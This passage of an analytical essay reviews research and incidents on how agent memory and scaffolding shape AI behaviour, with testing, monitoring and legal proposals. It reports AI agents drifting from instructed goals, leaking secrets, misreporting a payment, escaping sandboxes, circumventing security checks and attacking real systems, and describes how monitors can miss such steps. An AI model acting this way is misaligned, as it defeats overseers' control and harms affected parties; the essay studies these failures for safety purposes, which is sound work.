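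The score has no natural unit, so it is hard to judge how bad a 5 is. It also measures what is in the files, not what the agent later does. An agent whose notes read "no need to confirm small orders" might still confirm them.

### What models do with a long record

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied the reading stage. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and their ratings, and gave the records to seven models along with a new request. In one medical case, reassurance appeared to have earned good ratings in the record. When a patient reported having been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and advised deep breathing.

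Averaged over the models, 71.8% of responses were unsafe, compared with none when the models had no record. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst. These rates don't measure how often models respond unsafely in practice, because Shao and colleagues designed the records to make a bad shortcut look successful.

In a separate experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software repair tasks three times and saved the strategies it had learned. Shao and colleagues then gave it harmful coding requests, with and without the saved strategies in the prompt. They also tried adding a warning that memories are "for reference only" and that the agent must decide for itself:

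| Measure | No memory | Memory | Memory with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Harmful coding requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Unsafe responses in the 40 cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

The coding result is striking because the saved strategies came from ordinary repair work. But the comparison was between having the strategies and having nothing, so it can't show whether their content mattered or whether any long technical text would have made refusals less likely. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) deals with this problem in a different setting by using three conditions: no memory, neutral memory and biased memory. If $r_n$ is the rate of degraded tool use with neutral memory and $r_b$ the rate with biased memory, the effect of the bias is

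$$\Delta = r_b - r_n$$

Biased memories made every model tested worse at using tools when experimenters put the memories directly in the prompt, and the effect persisted when a memory system stored and retrieved them. Even a small fraction of biased entries could produce nearly the full effect.

Shao and colleagues also ran the whole cycle once, over 100 rounds of simulated customer service with Qwen2.5-72B. They tested the agent with ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was steady until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with high ratings. A single incident had apparently changed its behaviour, but one run with ten test requests is weak evidence of how often that happens.

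### Separating memory from the passage of time

A system's mistakes can become more frequent over months for reasons unrelated to memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found this when they ran an email assistant on an Enron employee's mailbox from before the company collapsed. Violations accumulated in the versions both with and without memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

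They therefore copied the memory after every 200 interactions and ran the same 40 requests with each copy, without letting the requests alter it. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the answer was unsafe with memory, the same model gave a safe answer without it, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the memory had supplied.

In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, each with about 4,000 interactions, several memory designs that searched widely through old material reached memory-induced violation rates of 30–50%. A design that kept only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Violation rates still rose over time when the interactions were shuffled, which suggests that the accumulated material mattered more than its order. The 40 requests came from a set that had already caused problems in a pilot, so rates for ordinary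 requests would be lower.

The second part of the experiment tested tool-using agents on 20 probes based on routine programming work. The agent's memory contained a note it had written about an earlier job, and following the note would expose a password or similar secret. Al-Tawaha and colleagues then added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process.) Violations rose with the amount of added text in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% (two of the 20 probes) on OpenClaw but reached 30% (six probes) on another platform, SecLaw. None of the agents flagged the unsafe step.

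This is good evidence that a growing store can make a system less safe without an attacker, but weak evidence that memory gives the system goals of its own. An assistant that sends one patient's details to another is probably still trying to answer the question, but doing it badly. The harmless notes about programming did not give the agents a reason to expose passwords. Al-Tawaha and colleagues think the extra text drew attention away from safety instructions and made passwords seem like a routine part of the work.

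### One agent's identity document

Some developers store a description of an agent's character as well as notes about its work. Tanner (2026), in *Measuring What Persists*, studied an agent called Ada, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and gets all its long-term memory from its scaffold. Ada's identity document, the Card, is 4,200 tokens long and includes eleven values, a description of Ada's voice, six sample replies and guidance on reasoning. Tanner asked seven questions with and without the Card in the prompt, usually 50 times each.

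Tanner measured how differently the replies began, on a scale from 0 (identical patterns) to about 0.83 (no patterns in common). The Card had the greatest possible effect on requests for an update on current research and for Ada's most uncertain belief. In a larger sample of 200 research updates, the replies had 55 different openings with the Card and one without it. The effect was smallest, at 0.28, when Tanner challenged Ada to prove that it had a persistent identity. He suggests that the Card has most influence where training has left no strong habit, and less where the model already has a standard answer, such as on whether it has an identity.

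The figure of 0.28 is doubtful, though. Tanner also reports that 78% of replies to the challenge began with "I" when the Card was present, while 94% began with "This" when it was absent. If these percentages describe the same replies, the distance must be at least about 0.55. The contrast between the two kinds of question would then be weaker than he suggests.

Tanner switched the whole Card on or off, so the experiment also can't show which part of it shapes Ada's behaviour. Most research updates opened with a stage direction in which Ada sets something down, and the model might have copied that style from a sample reply without using the eleven values. These openings are also better evidence about writing style than about goals.

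Tanner first believed that Ada's character faded as conversations grew longer. He later traced the effect to the repetitive text he had used as filler, and with varied text he found no change up to 150,000 tokens. In a preliminary test, ten turns of pressure to be agreeable suppressed Ada's usual openings, and reinserting the Card once did not restore them. Recent conversation may therefore outweigh a stored identity, but the test had no control condition. All these results come from one agent on one model, and Ada also contributed to the research.

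### Taking over another model's history

The most direct evidence about goals comes from a simulated investment fund. The simulation first appeared in *Technical Report* (2025), which linked goal drift to a growing tendency to continue existing patterns as the context filled up. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used it to test newer models. The system prompt instructs the model to maximise profit, while messages from other people press it to reduce emissions. The stocks that serve one aim work against the other, so the model's purchases show which it is pursuing. If $B_{\text{right}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal and $B_{\text{wrong}}$ the money in the others, then

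$$\text{drift} = 0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{wrong}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

Drift is 0 when the model invests everything in the right stocks, and 0.3 when it puts $70 in the right stocks and $30 in the wrong ones.

GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps, but the newer models stayed at or very near zero. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after its 30 steps, with its whole history in their context windows. In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps and the experimenters then rewrote its system prompt so that the goal became low emissions. The table gives the results for four of the models:

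| Model | Profit goal, own history | After taking over GPT-4o-mini's history | After its own goal was rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | No drift | Took up the drift | Kept the old goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No drift | Took up the drift | Switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | No drift | Usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it | Switched |
| GPT-5.1 | No drift | Kept to the right goal | Switched |

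A record of earlier actions was enough to make Qwen3-235B drift from the goal in its instructions, whether Qwen or another model had produced the record. GPT-5.1 kept to its instructed goal in both cases. Each experiment had ten runs, and results for several models varied a good deal between them. Menon and colleagues also found that a clearer system prompt eliminated GPT-5-mini's drift, so some apparent drift may have been confusion about what the instructions required. In another experiment, some models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks, which counts as drift on this measure but could be incompetence.

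These experiments kept the history in the context window throughout, so they did not test summarising or retrieval. They also covered only a few dozen steps and used models that are no longer the latest.

### Swapping the notes

A more complete experiment would exchange memories between two systems. Suppose model 1 runs a purchasing assistant in an office where late deliveries often stop work, and model 2 runs one in an office with plenty of stock and a tight budget. Both assistants start with no notes. After 200 orders, the first tends to choose fast suppliers and the second tends to choose cheap ones.

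The experimenters then freeze both notes files and test all four pairings of model and notes. Each pairing gets the same 500 new orders, with a choice between a faster supplier and a cheaper one that neither file mentions. These invented results give the share of orders that go to the faster supplier:

| Pairing | If the goal follows the notes | If it follows the weights | If it belongs to the pairing |
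|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, notes 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1, notes 2 | 22% | 78% | 20% |
| Model 2, notes 1 | 78% | 22% | 20% |
| Model 2, notes 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Let $y_{12}$ be the result for model 1 with notes 2, and so on. The average effect of the notes, the average effect of the weights and the interaction between them are

$$N = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{11} - y_{12}) + (y_{21} - y_{22})\big]$$

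$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(y_{11} - y_{21}) + (y_{12} - y_{22})\big]$$

$$I = (y_{11} - y_{12}) - (y_{21} - y_{22})$$

If the goal follows the notes, *N* is 58 points, *W* is 2 and *I* is 0. If it follows the weights, the values of *N* and *W* are swapped. If it depends on the combination of the two, *N* and *W* are both 30 and *I* is 60, because the preference for speed appears only when model 1 reads its own notes. Real results would probably be a mixture of these patterns.

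The company would learn which of its ordinary changes remove the preference. If the preference comes from the notes, it will survive a change of model and disappear when someone wipes the file. If it comes from the weights, the reverse is true. If it depends on the two together, either change will remove it.

The experimenters would have to delete direct instructions such as "choose the fastest supplier" from both files, because obeying one would show only that the model follows instructions. They would also need a neutral file of the same length, to check that the content of the notes matters. They could distinguish a goal from a habit by making the usual fast supplier slow and seeing whether the assistant looks for a faster one.

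They should then unfreeze the notes and let the swapped assistants work for another 200 orders. Model 2 might choose fast suppliers at first because of notes 1, then add lines about saving money until it was again choosing the cheapest ones. The notes would then control the preference for a few weeks, but the weights would control it in the long run. If model 2 kept adding lines about speed instead, the preference would have persisted after the model that first developed it was replaced.

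Menon and colleagues have filled in part of such a table, using conversation histories instead of notes. They tested GPT-4o-mini with its own drifting history, newer models with their own steady histories, and newer models with GPT-4o-mini's history. They did not test GPT-4o-mini with a newer model's steady history, and the interpretation depends on that result. Qwen3-235B drifted when given GPT-4o-mini's history. If GPT-4o-mini stayed on course with Qwen's history, the goal would seem to depend on the history. If it still drifted, then either a drifting history or a weak model would be enough to cause drift.

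### Dispositions that were already there

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that memory gives a system goals. The weights determine how the model responds to every possible prompt, and the notes reach the model only as part of a prompt. On this view, when the assistant acts on its notes, the notes only trigger dispositions the model already had.

The premises are correct, but they do not establish the sceptic's conclusion. The weights also determine how the model would respond to notes with the opposite content, so the same model is disposed to favour speed after reading one file and low prices after reading another. A list of its dispositions would not show which one the assistant will act on in December. Similarly, a spreadsheet program determines what every spreadsheet will display, but nobody could learn a company's budget by examining the program.

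The sceptic's case is stronger on susceptibility, because how readily a model continues a pattern in its notes depends on its training. GPT-5.1 kept to its goal when given the same history that made Qwen3-235B drift, and GPT-5 was less easily misled than Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 40 cases that Shao and colleagues wrote. A developer who reduced this tendency in a model would make every product built on it less likely to drift, whatever the product's notes contained. The "for reference only" warning also changed how the models treated their records, but it removed less than a third of the unsafe responses.

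The evidence for new goals is also weaker than the evidence for new behaviour. The agent that began granting refunds might have been pursuing high ratings, or it might have been following a crude rule about refunds while still trying to serve customers. Reversing the ratings, so that refunds earned low ones, would help distinguish these explanations. Qwen3-235B came closer to having a persistent goal when it continued to pursue profit after its instructions changed. But the experimenters had given it that goal, and they observed the model for only ten more steps.

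The distinction would affect how the purchasing company fixes the assistant that splits large orders. If the habit depends on a few lines in the notes, deleting them should end it. But if those lines only trigger a general tendency to work around obstacles, the assistant may soon find another way to avoid the clerk and record that in its notes too.

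## How to test and supervise the system under each answer

Someone at the purchasing company has to choose tests for the assistant, decide when to repeat them, keep records, and know what to switch off if it starts splitting orders. The four views lead to different choices on each. The table lists each view's choices separately, though most supervisors would combine several.

| | Whole system | Model itself | Set of parts | Shared goals |
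|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to test | The assistant with its own tools and notes, on complete purchasing jobs | The weights, in a standard scaffold and in the strongest one the testers can build | Each component, and what passes between components | Groups of processes, to see whether they work for the same ends |
| What calls for a new test | A new model, prompt, tool or permission, or a large change in the notes | New weights | A change to any component or connection | Signs that processes have started or stopped working together |
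| What to log | Each job from request to outcome, with a copy of the notes at the time | The model version and full prompt behind each output | What each component receives and passes on | Messages, shared files and transfers of work or money |
| Where to set permissions | On the assistant's account | In the weights, by training the model to refuse certain requests | On each component | On the group, for example one spending limit for all its members |
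| What shutting it down covers | The running loop, its credentials and its notes; other instances of the model continue | Every instance of the model in every product; notes and credentials stay for a replacement | The faulty component or its credential; everything else continues | Every process with the goal, whatever model it uses, plus the notes and credentials it could use to carry on |

Suppose the toner and furniture assistants share a notes file, and the furniture assistant has falsely written that supplier B has closed. Shutting down the furniture assistant as a whole system would also remove its notes, so the toner assistant would lose them too. Withdrawing only the furniture model would leave the false line in place. An engineer who treats the system as parts would delete the line and keep both assistants running. A supervisor who groups processes by their goals would first check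 whether the two assistants were working together, and stop both if they were.

Under every view, an order stands once the supplier has it. Someone has to go through the open orders separately.

### The three changes again

The four views would have the company respond to the three changes as follows:

| Change | Whole system | Model itself | Set of parts | Shared goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, same notes | Test the assistant again on whole jobs | Test the new weights | Test the new model and how it uses the old notes | Test whether the old preferences survive |
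| Empty notes file | Test again from the empty file | Nothing | Check every component that relied on the file | Test whether the old preferences have gone |
| Two models, one file | Test both assistants again | Nothing | Test who can write to the file and whether entries carry labels | Test whether the assistants now act together |

All four views require tests when the model changes, so a supervisor could require them without deciding which view is right, though the tests would differ. A company that assesses only the model could rely on results from the developer or an outside laboratory. Under the other views, somebody has to run the new model with the old notes, because the line about leaking toner may affect that model differently.

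The answers differ most on whether to test the assistant after its notes are wiped. Wiping them leaves the weights unchanged, so the model view requires no test, but the next day the assistant may buy a second set of twelve chairs. A whole-system test would catch this only if one of the test jobs included an earlier order that had not arrived.

A cheap compromise is to run a short, fixed set of jobs after any change, and the full set only if the results change. Twenty jobs at $2 each would cost $40. But if the assistant's error rate rose from 5% to 10%, the expected number of errors in twenty jobs would rise only from one to two, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The short set will usually miss a gradual decline in performance, though it can detect a collapse.

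### Whole jobs in two laboratories

In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues describe a 2026 exercise in which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested agents on twelve office tasks, none of which involved an attacker. While welcoming a new employee, handling a refund or booking a flight, for example, an agent would come across information it should not pass on.

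In one task, the agent schedules a meeting with another firm and emails all the participants a summary of their last meeting. The notes from that meeting also include a reminder that the agent's company may sue the other firm. The agent should send this reminder only to its colleagues.

Each institute wrote six of the tasks and built its own test software. Both ran all twelve tasks ten times with each of three unnamed models, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model played the user and marked the logs against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria per task. Baek and colleagues kept these criteria factual where they could. For example, a criterion might be whether any email contained an access key, which leaves less room for argument than whether an email contained anything sensitive.

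The table gives the share of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety:

| Model and tasks | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, Singapore's tasks | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Model B, Singapore's tasks | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Model C, Singapore's tasks | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Model A, Korea's tasks | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Model B, Korea's tasks | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Model C, Korea's tasks | 19.2% | 18.3% |

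(Singapore left out 17 runs of Korea's tasks that reached the limit on steps.)

Baek and colleagues stress how hard it was to reproduce scores with separately built software, but five of the six pairs of total scores are within five points. In the sixth, Model B scored 23 points lower on Singapore's tasks in Korea's software. Nearly all of that difference was in correctness, since its runs were fully safe 100% of the time in one country's software and 98.3% in the other's. Like Gringras's experiment, this suggests that some combinations of model and scaffold behave in ways that the average doesn't predict.

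The exercise also shows why testers should score usefulness and safety separately. In one of Singapore's tasks, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices, which the agent is not allowed to reveal. Two of the three models met every correctness criterion in every run but never met all the safety criteria.

An agent that fails early can look safe because it never reaches the risky step. Baek and colleagues therefore marked a safety criterion as not applicable if the step had not happened, and reported how often they did so. The highest rate was 19.1%, for model C on Korea's tasks in Korea's software. Counting those cases as safe would have inflated the weakest agent's safety score.

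The agents' own reports were too unreliable to serve as a log. In a flight-booking run, the agent said the payment had gone through, although it had not checked the page. It then described a reservation page it had never seen and put the flights in the user's calendar. A supervisor of the purchasing assistant would need the payment provider's response as well as the assistant's message to the manager.

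This kind of test takes a lot of preparation, and the setup itself can fail. The simulated user sometimes invented booking details, and in about 5% of Singapore's runs it started acting as the assistant. When people checked a sample of the model's marking, they agreed with it on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea.

Tests are most likely to miss rare failures. If an agent leaks a password in one run out of 200, there is about a 95% chance ($0.995^{10}$) that ten test runs will show no leak.

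### Faults inside a successful job

A whole-job test may also fail to show which component needs repair. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in individual components while agents did whole jobs. They ran agents based on GPT-4o on three simulated cloud-computing tasks, three times each, and compared the logs with a list of what the agents should have looked up and in what order.

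In one task, the agent had to secure a storage area that had exposed sensitive data. It succeeded in every run, but only a third of the runs included the necessary checks before it acted, and it retrieved 13.1% of the relevant memories. An agent that works this way may succeed only because the information it missed happened not to matter.

Someone has to write the list of expected steps for every task, and the list may penalise a valid route that its author didn't think of. Using a model as the judge is easier and cost only six cents for all three tasks. But when several agents diagnosed a slow payment service, the judge gave them 100% in every category. The log checks showed that they had finished the job in a third of runs and had never consulted the policy before acting. A more elaborate judge, an agent that designed and ran its own tests, cost 96 cents and passed the storage agent on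 all six tests. Nine runs are too few for precise percentages, but the disagreement is large enough to take seriously.

### When one component changes

Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that most audits examine either a model or component in isolation, or a finished application from the outside. Auditing components in isolation misses effects that arise only in combination, and auditing an application from the outside may detect a bad result without revealing how it came about. Neumann and Singh call the way components' effects build on one another a "cascade".

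Their example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee tells it that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another firm's software classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee's moment of stress becomes a formal report, even though each component may have worked as its maker intended.

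Neumann and Singh propose directions for research and report no measurements. They want methods that follow data from one component to the next, compare different configurations, and check whether safety components still work when their surroundings change. An audit of the purchasing assistant along these lines might go as follows:

1. The company saves fifty past jobs, including the text that passed between components at each step.
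2. It changes one thing, so that retrieval returns ten passages instead of three.
3. It runs the fifty jobs again, several times each, and compares the text at every step with the saved version.
4. Where the text differs, it finds out whether later components corrected the difference, passed it on or made it worse.

Suppose the system still places the right order in all fifty jobs. But the longer passages fill the context window sooner, so the scaffold compacts more conversations, and in eight jobs the summary leaves out the rule about employees' home addresses. None of the fifty jobs involves a home delivery, so an outcome test would miss the problem. The audit would reveal the missing rule before anyone orders a chair for Dana.

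Testing only the components downstream of the change would save the company little money with the purchasing assistant, because each component is downstream of the others. Retrieval affects what the model reads, the model writes the notes, and retrieval searches the notes. The audit therefore costs about as much as testing the whole assistant, plus the expense of storing and comparing the text at each step.

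The company can also audit only what it can see. Neumann and Singh point out that each firm in a supply chain usually sees and controls just the components it manages. If the model's provider changes a safety filter, the purchasing company may not know. Running a few saved jobs every night would give it some chance of noticing.

### Testing along a path of experience

A change in the notes needs no announcement, because it happens in ordinary use. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, argue that for systems which keep learning, testers should study how behaviour develops and stop relying on one test at release. They write the output as a draw from

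$$p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x)$$

where $x$ is the request and $z_{s,t}$ is everything the system has retained by turn $t$ of session $s$. In a frozen system, $z$ never changes, so results from release day remain valid. The purchasing assistant's notes are part of $z$, so $z$ changes whenever the assistant writes a new line.

Ideally, testers would repeat their tests after every change in $z$. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for systems that adapt often and differently for each user. They propose that testers run many copies through long histories in a sandbox before release. Testers would write some of the histories, simulated users would produce others, and some copies would choose their own next step. At intervals, the testers would switch off learning, run ordinary tests and then let the copies continue. (Al-Tawaha and colleagues did something similar when they copied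 an agent's memory every 200 interactions.)

The results would show the range of habits the system can develop. Testers could also use them to train a monitor that forecasts how a particular customer's copy will change, based on its current state and upcoming work.

For the purchasing assistant, the company might run 20 copies through six simulated months, with 100 test jobs at the end of each month. That makes 12,000 test jobs, or $24,000 at $2 each, before the cost of the simulated orders. If a harmful habit develops in one history out of 50, the probability that none of the 20 copies develops it is

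$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing the habit at least once, the company would need about 150 copies, and the test jobs would cost $180,000.

Even a large sandbox can't reveal everything. Tiny differences in the notes could lead to very different habits, as in the urn example, and forecasts would then soon fail. The system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, only some of which appear in the sandbox. Any number of good histories would therefore be too few to rule out a bad pattern, although a single bad history proves that one exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues report no experiments of their own, so the severity of these problems in real assistants is unknown.

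They also recommend that developers design a system's learning so that others can test it. A developer could limit how much the system learns between checks, or pause learning when the monitor's forecasts become unreliable. The purchasing company could stop saving new notes after 200 orders until someone repeats the tests. That limit would give a whole-system supervisor a workable definition of a "large change in the notes".

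### Checking what goes into the notes

The company could also check each memory entry before the scaffold saves it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* would require every entry to have an authenticated source, pass an authorisation check, and have a record that traces it through any summaries to the original event. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) instead tests whether the history of interactions supported the entry when the system saved it.

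The line "Large orders: split to avoid delay" would probably pass a check on its source, because it came from a conversation with the office manager, who has authority over the assistant. Comparing the line with the conversation would reveal the error, since she allowed the split only once. But the same comparison would not flag a password she had typed, which the assistant should not keep.

Any check will also reject some good notes, and *Memory Is a Derivation* counts both these errors and the bad notes that the check misses. Suppose the assistant writes 200 notes a month, four of them unsupported. A checker that catches three of the four and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest will discard about ten good notes. If one of those recorded the chairs on order, the check could cause the kind of mistake that memory should prevent.

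*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that no widely used criterion for what to store takes account of an entry's authority and origin. It describes one design that leaves the decision to users, who can see, edit and delete what the agent remembers. The office manager would probably recognise the mistake about splitting orders as soon as she read it. But at twenty seconds a line, reading the month's notes would take her a little over an hour, and she would have to keep reading carefully even though most lines were about toner.

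Some bad notes will get through, so the company also needs a way to undo them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes keeping the raw record alongside the summaries, so that the system can correct a summary that has drifted. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves versions of an agent's whole memory, and a user can restore one by its number or by describing the state they want. Restoring June's notes in December would remove the line about splitting orders, but it would also remove every open order recorded since June. It wouldn't change anything the furniture assistant had copied into its own file.

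### Permissions for one job at a time

Permissions limit the damage when a bad note or forged email does influence the model. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), which reviews security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommends granting tools, credentials and working time separately for each task. Each run should have its own credentials, which should serve a narrow purpose and expire early. Software that the agent can't alter should enforce these limits, because an instruction in the prompt is not enough.

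For the toner order, the company could replace its standing card with a card number that only supplier B can charge, up to $312, until the end of the day. If a fraudster then persuades the model to pay a different account, the payment fails. Giving each assistant its own credentials also lets the company tell from the logs which one made a payment.

Raftari writes the check on a proposed action $a$ as a product of four conditions:

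$$\text{Allow}(a) = \mathbf{1}[a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{scope}}]\;\mathbf{1}[\text{resource}(a) \in \mathcal{W}]\;\mathbf{1}[\text{risk}(a) < \tau]\;\mathbf{1}[q_t = \text{valid}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 if it is false, so one false condition blocks the action. The action must be of a permitted kind, use something on the approved list $\mathcal{W}$ and have a risk below the threshold $\tau$, and the authorisation $q_t$ must still be valid.

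This wouldn't stop the assistant from splitting an order, because each $320 payment is a permitted purchase from an approved supplier and below the $500 limit. The scaffold would have to add up payments over, say, a week, and include both assistants' payments if they might be working together. It would then also stop two unrelated $300 orders, so the clerk would have more requests to approve.

More requests can make the clerk's approval less meaningful. Raftari warns that reviewers may routinely confirm whatever the agent recommends, and suggests including prohibited requests in controlled tests to see how many they reject. He would also compare the shortest time an action could take to do harm with the time needed to raise an alert, make a decision and stop the action. If a payment takes a second and the clerk replies in an hour, the scaffold has to hold the payment until she answers.

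Narrow permissions take staff time because someone has to define them for every type of job, and mistakes in the definitions cause delays by blocking legitimate work. Narrow permissions also don't prevent bad decisions within the limits, such as the assistant using its one-day card to buy the wrong toner.

### Watching the whole sequence

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's instructions called for publishing them on a public site. The model spent about an hour finding a way past its sandbox's limits, then published the results. Earlier models had given up when they reached those limits.

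In another case, the model got around a security check that had blocked it, using steps that could each look acceptable. A supervisor who approved actions one at a time might have allowed a result that nobody would have approved.

OpenAI suspended access to the model, built tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long jobs. OpenAI also built a monitor that examines the whole session so far. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if it was a false alarm. A similar monitor could connect the purchasing assistant's two payments of $320 with one request for $640 of paper.

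OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but gives no figures, and the replays did not always produce the same behaviour. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be of low severity. One was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. If OpenAI rated it low because nothing happened, the rating depends more on luck than on what the model tried to do.

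OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later. The monitor interrupted legitimate work too often at first, and OpenAI has continued to adjust it.

Reading whole sequences can also be expensive. A monitor that reread a 1,000-step session from the beginning after every step would read

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 1{,}000 = 500{,}500$$

steps in all. Checking after every fiftieth step would reduce this to 10,500, but up to 49 steps could pass before the monitor noticed a problem. For a model that can send payments, that may be too late.

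Some problems also span more than one session. The purchasing assistant's habit of splitting orders develops over weeks, and a monitor that watched each agent separately during the attack on Hugging Face would have seen hundreds of sessions. Raftari proposes another monitor that looks across runs for agents that share information or turn to the same outside target. Anyone who groups processes by their goals would need this kind of monitor, though it can only identify a possible group and can't show that the members share a goal.

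### Where the failures of 2026 lay

Readers can use Raftari's review to consider which of these measures would have helped in real incidents. All three sets of incidents began in tests of hacking skill. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment. Anthropic's models had internet access because a contractor had misconfigured the environment, and some attacked real systems during what their instructions described as an exercise. Google's Gemini also had unintended internet access and entered the systems of three organisations. Google said Gemini stopped in all three cases, but only after gaining access.

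Raftari distinguishes escapes from accidental exposure. The table sorts the failures in his account by location instead:

| Company | In the model | In another component | In a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents kept looking for a way through tasks that were extremely hard or impossible | A shared software service had security flaws | Separate runs exchanged messages through that service, and warnings did not lead anyone to stop the tests |
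| Anthropic | Models showed motivated reasoning and did harm in pursuit of a narrow goal | The contractor's environment had live internet access | The prompt described an offline simulation while the network was open |
| Google | Gemini used guessed or exposed passwords without confirming that it had permission | The test environment had unintended internet access | A fictional target had the same name as a real company |

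The evidence is uneven because Raftari relies mainly on the companies' own accounts and press reports. Google had published no technical report, so he treats the details of the Google case as provisional.

Testing the models would have found part of the problem. Anthropic reported that one internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, which suggests that models differ in whether they stop. Testers could measure this by telling a model it is offline, connecting it to a controlled imitation of the internet, and checking whether it stops and reports the contradiction.

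Checking the network before each test would have been simpler, and it could have prevented the Anthropic and Google incidents whatever the models were inclined to do. For those two companies, inspecting components is the best-supported approach.

Failures in the connections between components are easier to miss. A prompt that describes an offline exercise is harmless when the network is closed, and an open network may be fine for a test that needs it. Separate inspectors for prompts and networks could each approve their part even when the offline prompt is paired with the open network. The model would then receive false information about its environment, so someone has to compare the prompt with the network settings.

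Logs have a similar weakness. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 sessions but missed a January incident, which the company later found in sessions the review had left out. A company that relies on logs should compare the number of runs it examined with the number it started.

OpenAI struggled to decide what to stop. Its monitoring detected suspicious activity on 27 June, but the tests continued. After an outage, staff removed the compromised service and cancelled credentials, then resumed testing. The agents set up a new message board in the rebuilt service, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Staff had shut down a faulty component, as recommended in the parts column of the first table, but the agents still had the same difficult tasks and a way to communicate.

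Raftari concludes that the people on call need authority to halt all related runs, cancel credentials, isolate the affected systems and preserve the records. They should restart only when they have evidence that they have fixed both the latest break-in and its cause. He presents the full programme as hypotheses and has not tested it. Stopping every related run would also interrupt many that were working properly.

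If the purchasing company's two assistants share a notes file, a stop like this would cover both of them, along with their cards and email logins. It should freeze the notes and leave wiping them until later, because the file may contain the only record of how the assistant learned to split orders.

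## Who answers for the system in law

Stopping the assistants and freezing their notes doesn't settle who pays for the orders they already placed or who has to report what happened. Lawmakers mostly chose to regulate the model, the whole system or both. None of the main rules requires anyone to count agents. The duties fall on people and companies according to what each built, sold or used.

### Models and systems in the EU

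The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for systems and models. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to produce outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". The purchasing assistant fits this definition because it infers from a request which order to place. It would still fit if its notes file were empty, because the definition doesn't require a system to adapt.

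A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. *Recital 97*, part of the EU AI Act's preamble, separates models from systems for legal certainty. Under the recital, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, the first draft did not cover general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them as generative AI spread.

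The developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation about it and give information to companies that build the model into their own systems. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists this information as Annex XII of the EU AI Act. These companies can therefore expect an account of what the model can and cannot do, but not of their own notes files, which the developer has never seen.

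Under Article 3, a provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that placing something on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. A company that builds an assistant only for its own staff doesn't place it on the market but does put it into service, so the company is the assistant's provider. The company is also the "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority.

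A company that retrains someone else's model can take on a model provider's duties too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Adding a memory store or a payment tool involves no retraining, so it does not count toward that threshold. A company that buys a model could still change what the model does far more with such additions than with a little retraining.

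The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models takes more account of the surrounding software. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to consider tools and scaffolding when they assess severe risks. But they can do this only for uses they can foresee, and they can't test how a system will behave with six months of one customer's notes in its memory.

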